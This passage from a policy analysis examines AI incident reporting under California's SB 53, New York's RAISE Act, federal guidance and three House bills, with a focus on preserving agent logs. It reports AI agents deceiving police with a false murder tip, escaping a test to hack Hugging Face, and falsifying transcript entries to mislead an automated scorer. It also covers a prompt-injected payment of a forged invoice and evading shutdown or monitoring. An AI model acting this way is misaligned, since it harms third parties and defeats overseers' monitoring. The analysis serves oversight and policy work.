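California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so the law wouldn't have penalised Anthropic for taking 72 days to find the tip. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it. If the tip had been reportable, that delay would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

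### Whether the tip was reportable, and what the state would see

Neither law would have required a report of the false tip. Nobody died or was injured, Claude deceived the police, not its developer, and a false witness statement falls far short of a catastrophe. Haiku is also Anthropic's smallest type of model, so its training may not have passed the threshold. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

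The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It included a model acting without a user's request, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. That could have covered some near-misses, though probably not Claude's false police tip.

The Hugging Face attack is a closer case under SB 53. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them, which looks like an attempt to get around a developer's monitoring. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply. OpenAI could reply that the false entries were small experiments and didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It would have more trouble arguing that the model was only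 a research project, because SB 53's definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

Even when an incident is reportable, the initial report to California only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved internal use. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to attach the log or preserve it. A paragraph would be enough to describe the attack on Hugging Face in such a report, but METR needed about 1,300 transcripts to understand it.

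The public can't read the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. New York's amended law largely copies this approach, but its new office can write rules and may ask for more detail.

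The state would still need another power to see a log, such as the subpoena power that California's attorney general used on OpenAI. The report can alert the attorney general to an incident worth investigating if the office that receives it passes it on in time. If a developer deletes its records after 30 days and takes the full 15 days to report, the state has about two weeks to act, or less if the developer didn't discover the incident on the first day.

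### The White House and voluntary guidance

President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, five days before Anthropic published its report. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the task force responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional".

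Reporting is legally optional, at least for now. The White House can't create a general duty to report just by announcing one, and no federal statute specifically requires developers to report what their agents do. Refusing would still be risky for a company that wants government contracts. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The process doesn't appear to have been published.

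The next day, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's stated or implied limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

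The visa applications fit the definition well, since the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment. The false tip fits less clearly. Anthropic had told Claude to make up tasks on real web pages and hadn't banned using forms, so Anthropic could argue that Claude broke no explicit rule. But the guidance also covers implied limits, and any sensible operator would assume that an agent shouldn't invent evidence about a murder. Both incidents would be far easier to report under this definition than under SB 53.

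An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, for example through a prompt injection. If the purchasing agent paid the forged €200,000 invoice because it obeyed hidden commands in the forged web page, the payment wasn't primarily a control incident. If nobody told the agent to ignore its instruction to pay only known suppliers and it did so anyway, the payment could be one, and NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. Somebody has to read the log before the company can know which kind of incident to report.

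The guidance also covers evidence in more detail than either state law. Hoefer notes that it calls on companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse the root cause. Tamper-resistant storage would stop an agent from rewriting old entries but, like a hash, it wouldn't reveal that the agent had falsified a result during the run.

Practices include notifying the government and coordinating with affected parties. Companies should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This could help someone who receives a strange message and suspects that an AI agent wrote it, though the Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect anything.

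Voluntary guidance can gain some legal force. A plaintiff suing for negligence can cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, so a developer that kept no usable logs might have to explain why. SB 53 lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to its own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose the alternative and failed to follow it would break California law. California doesn't appear to have designated the October guidance, and its voluntary wording may make it a poor candidate.

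The government is still working out who should do what after an incident. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting attended by more than 400 people. It lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as subjects for future work, along with evidence collection and information sharing. If a developer reports an incident but the software firm holds the only surviving log, a reporting scheme has to require the firm to keep it.

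### Why companies may prefer not to report

A frank incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards didn't work. Other developers could use it to avoid the same mistake, but as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it to establish what the company knew and when.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October cited the company's own admissions, and Congressman Greg Casar used METR's report against it. Those uses were legitimate, but a lawyer advising the next company may well recommend writing less.

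Companies may be most tempted to keep quiet about near-misses, because outsiders may not notice when an agent nearly sends a false tip and stops. These reports are useful because near-misses usually outnumber accidents and can show which safeguards fail repeatedly. Hoefer writes that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends that reporting rules cover near-misses and that governments find ways to encourage early, candid reports.

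Aviation offers a model. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near-misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. NASA can't punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

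A similar scheme for AI would need more evidence. Radar and the crews of other aircraft can often confirm a pilot's account of a near-miss, whereas a developer may hold the only complete record of what its agent almost did. An agency that received only a description couldn't tell whether the company had left something out, as Cruise did when it didn't mention that its car had dragged a woman. The agency should be able to inspect the log behind any report it chooses.

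Employees also need protection, because they may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against employees who take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but it covers only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. An engineer who came across the false murder tip would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The RAISE Act has no employee protections of its own.

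The main objection to protecting companies that report incidents is that they could use the protection to hide their own fault. A developer might quickly report its most embarrassing incident so that nobody could use the facts against it. If the protection covered the log itself, the manufacturer that lost €200,000 would be worse off than if the developer had never reported anything.

Lawmakers can avoid this by protecting the report but not the evidence behind it. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure does this. It bars courts from admitting a company's report to the government as evidence, but still allows discovery of records that the company didn't create solely for that report. Under such a rule, the purchasing agent's developer could tell the government that it had known for months about a weakness in its defences against forged web pages. The manufacturer couldn't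 use that statement as evidence in court, but it could still demand the log of the payment and the engineers' earlier emails about the weakness.

Plaintiffs would lose the company's own explanation, which may be the clearest account of what went wrong. That loss is reasonable only if it leads companies to write reports they otherwise never would, and if the developer must also preserve the log and tell the victim that an AI agent was involved. SB 53 requires neither preservation nor notice. A developer could therefore file a confidential report on time, then delete the log under its usual schedule before the victim knew whom to ask for it.

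## Bills in Congress on AI incident records

A federal law could require developers to save an agent's decision log and to tell the agent's victims that an AI system was involved. California's SB 53 does not require either step. House members introduced three bills on AI incidents in the summer of 2026, but none would require a developer to keep the log from the moment it discovers an incident.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25. It would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous behaviour and capabilities in their models. Two more House bills followed on July 23, two days after OpenAI said publicly that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu with Moran's support, would let the Department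 of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create federal oversight of the largest developers.

Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act from a much broader text, the Great American AI Act. They had released that 269-page draft for discussion on June 4. The draft's reporting duties resembled those of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

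| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a company report? | Stolen or altered model weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near-misses | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitoring, loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
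| How soon? | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 7 days | 15 days |
| Who could demand records? | A licensed verifier, then the Commerce and Justice Departments | Commerce, by inspection or subpoena | DHS, by subpoena |
| Does it name logs? | No | No | Only "telemetry", which it doesn't define |
| How long must companies keep them? | 5 years for material that supports an assessment; otherwise silent | Silent | From a DHS order, with no end date |
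| Who enforces it, and what is the maximum penalty? | US attorney general, plus participating states for most duties; $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Commerce, with help from the Justice Department; $2 million a day | DHS, with help from the Justice Department; $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| What stays secret? | Incident reports and assessment material | Reports, including from courts | Nonpublic information given to DHS |
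| Does it override state law? | Yes, on incident reporting by developers | Only public-records laws, plus limits on how states use reports | Only public-records laws |

The bills also cover different companies. The FRONTIER Act uses California's threshold of 10^26 calculations. Lieu's bill applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing. Moran's bill leaves the threshold to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to set it.

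### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

Rep. Ted Lieu cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass the Kill Switch Act. He told CNBC that "we need to get this bill across the finish line this year" because advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

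DHS would have a good argument that the exclusion for red-teaming did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing," which has no such limit. The sponsors should say that the exclusion ends when an agent reaches a system outside the test.

Moran's bill has a narrower exception. It excuses a developer from reporting only if the sole cause of the behaviour was a test designed to provoke it, the model wasn't in commercial use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in commercial use. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, but had told its agents to use only the intended flaw. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack if the Commerce Department had put the model on its list.

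The FRONTIER Act probably covers the attack too. Unlike SB 53, it counts a loss of control even if nobody dies or is injured. It doesn't define loss of control, but agents that escape a test and break into another company seem to fit. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the attack, one of the bill's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models.

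The Kill Switch Act may be too broad when applied outside tests. It treats a model as out of control if the model pursues any goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A purchasing agent that follows hidden commands in a forged web page and pays €200,000 to a criminal could meet that definition, and DHS would then receive many reports about ordinary fraud.

### When the duty to keep records begins

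The text of Lieu's bill requires a company to preserve its model's "weights and telemetry" as soon as practicable after DHS issues an emergency order. DHS can issue the order only after it determines that an incident has occurred. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as one to preserve "forensic records".

The log could easily be gone before the developer reports the incident. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days and discovers an incident on day 20, its 15-day reporting period ends on day 35. It could report that day, five days after deleting the log, without having broken the bill's preservation rule.

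Even an order issued quickly might not save the right records. "Telemetry" usually means data that a system sends automatically about its own operation, such as errors and response times. DHS could argue that the term includes the agent's prompts, tool calls and chain of thought, and a company could argue that it doesn't. A definition that listed those items would settle the question.

The duty to preserve the weights is more useful because it would let investigators rerun a task on the original model, which METR mostly couldn't do at OpenAI. Neither of the other bills includes this duty.

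The FRONTIER Act would require developers and their outside verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years. This would include any transcript a verifier relied on, but developers could follow their normal deletion schedule for transcripts that no verifier had looked at.

Moran's bill doesn't set a retention period. The Commerce Department could order a company to produce records it had left out of a report, but not records it had deleted. The bill lets the department write the rules it needs to carry out the law, and requiring companies to save the log behind every report would be a sensible use of that power.

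### Who could read the log

Lieu's bill would grant the widest power to demand records. DHS could subpoena documents in connection with the law, and the text doesn't limit who must answer. If the developer had deleted its copy of a log, DHS could seek it from the software firm that built the agent or the bank whose payment service the agent used.

Moran's bill appears to let the Commerce Department subpoena only developers and others with duties under the bill, and only to check whether they complied. For example, Commerce could demand a transcript to check whether a company had described an incident honestly. It would have no comparable power over a software firm that only built an agent on someone else's model.

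The FRONTIER Act doesn't include a subpoena power, but it offers a longer route to the log:

1. The Commerce Department licenses independent verification organisations, which must show that they are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years hires one to assess how it manages catastrophic risk.
3. The verifier can demand unredacted records, and access to staff and systems, if it reasonably needs them.
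4. After a serious incident, the department can order an extra assessment.
5. The Commerce and Justice Departments can then ask for the unredacted report and the material that supports it.

A developer that refused its verifier access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day and a court order. The verifier would have to disclose in its report any material limit on its access. METR had no such legal backing at OpenAI and needed the company's agreement for each visit.

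The developer would still choose its verifier, which might hesitate to upset a client worth millions of dollars. Because the verifier's job is to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, the developer could also argue that the verifier doesn't need the full log of one incident. The duty to hire a verifier wouldn't start until at least a year after the department licensed the first verifier.

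Somewhat smaller developers would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. The auditor could see relevant records, but the company could forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Cybergenetics first offered Corey Pickett's expert similar terms, though it allowed handwritten notes.

None of the three bills gives an injured person a right to the log or requires the developer to tell that person that an AI agent caused the harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the furniture manufacturer could send the Commerce Department its own confidential report about the forged invoice. The department would have to review reports from developers but not reports from the public.

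### What the government could do with a report

Moran argued that his bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly" when a powerful system goes wrong (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). To encourage companies to report, the bill bars the use of their reports against them in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings. Plaintiffs couldn't obtain the reports in discovery either.

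Like the 2022 law on cyberattacks, the bill protects only the report and any material that a company creates solely for the report. The manufacturer could therefore still demand the original log in a lawsuit.

But Moran's bill says that federal, state and local governments may not use the information in a report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting law itself. They could still respond to a danger, or hold the company liable using evidence they obtained independently. If the Commerce Department passed a report to the FBI, and the FBI then asked OpenAI for the transcripts, OpenAI could object that this evidence wasn't independent, because prosecutors wouldn't have known what to ask for without the report.

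Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by keeping reports out of evidence while letting authorities use them as leads. Otherwise, a company might report an incident partly to make it harder to investigate.

The bill would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders and several committee chairs about reports, within 48 hours if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A committee with subpoena power could then ask for the log.

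The other two bills keep what companies submit from the public but don't bar its use in court. A victim who sued could ask for the developer's incident report as well as its log. This is fairer to the victim, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the report short.

### The dispute over state reporting laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. According to a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, among the laws the Act would displace.

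One sponsor, the California Democrat Scott Peters, praised the bill for setting uniform standards in place of a patchwork of fifty states' rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that many companies made the same argument about the June draft. A single form and deadline would be simpler for a developer in the hours after an incident.

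The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter". The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, welcomed the narrower override and the strong auditing rules but asked for improvements (Capitol Releases).

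In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general opposed a broader proposal, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, because they feared Congress would stop them from protecting residents without replacing the state protections. The Senate later removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

The FRONTIER Act's override would probably reduce states' access to logs less than that history suggests. Reports under SB 53 don't have to include logs, and they go to California's emergency services office. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could sign up to receive the federal reports directly, and could sue a developer that failed to file one. The attorney general might then learn of an incident within days, while the log still existed.

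The attorney general could then subpoena the log, because the bill preserves state laws that apply to businesses generally. Alabama's demand for OpenAI's records relied on a consumer protection law of this kind. OpenAI might argue that handing over test records counts as disclosure about catastrophic risk, a subject the bill also reserves to the federal government, but the exception for general laws should defeat that argument. A state could probably even require developers to keep logs for a year, because the bill doesn't list record-keeping among the subjects it reserves.

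The bigger problem is timing, because the override has no delayed start date and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. State reports could stop months before federal ones began. The department may also choose not to write the rules that states would need to sign up for the federal reports. Congress could fix both problems by delaying the override until the federal system is running and states can join it.

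The LessWrong post also warns that the federal rules might not survive review after displacing the state ones. It criticises the sponsors for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could use the new federal channel to report an incident the company had hidden, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing them for it.

### Anthropic's draft and the January deadline

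In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web. Under the draft, outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence, so a regulator couldn't revoke the licence of an evaluator that had accepted too little access. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

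Anthropic's draft would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and gather more evidence in the meantime. The government would therefore need the company's records sooner under Anthropic's draft.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have held talks on AI legislation, and two more House plans emerged in late November. Neither the talks nor the plans appear to have produced a published text, so the public can't tell how they would treat decision logs.

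Safety groups praised the Kill Switch Act mainly as a way to stop dangerous models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "commonsense safeguard", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Moran thought a separate bill on reporting would be more likely to win support from both parties, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters.

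None of the three bills appears to have got past a House committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. Subramanyam pushed for the committee to amend and vote on it in September, but there is no public sign that the committee did.

All three bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. No sponsor or incoming committee chair appears to have publicly promised to reintroduce one. Lieu and Trahan belong to the party that will control the House, which should help their bills if they are reintroduced. Moran's would probably need a Democrat to take it up, and Lieu, who has already worked with him, would be an obvious choice. When reintroducing the bills, sponsors could also easily add the missing requirement that a developer save the log as soon as it learns of an incident.
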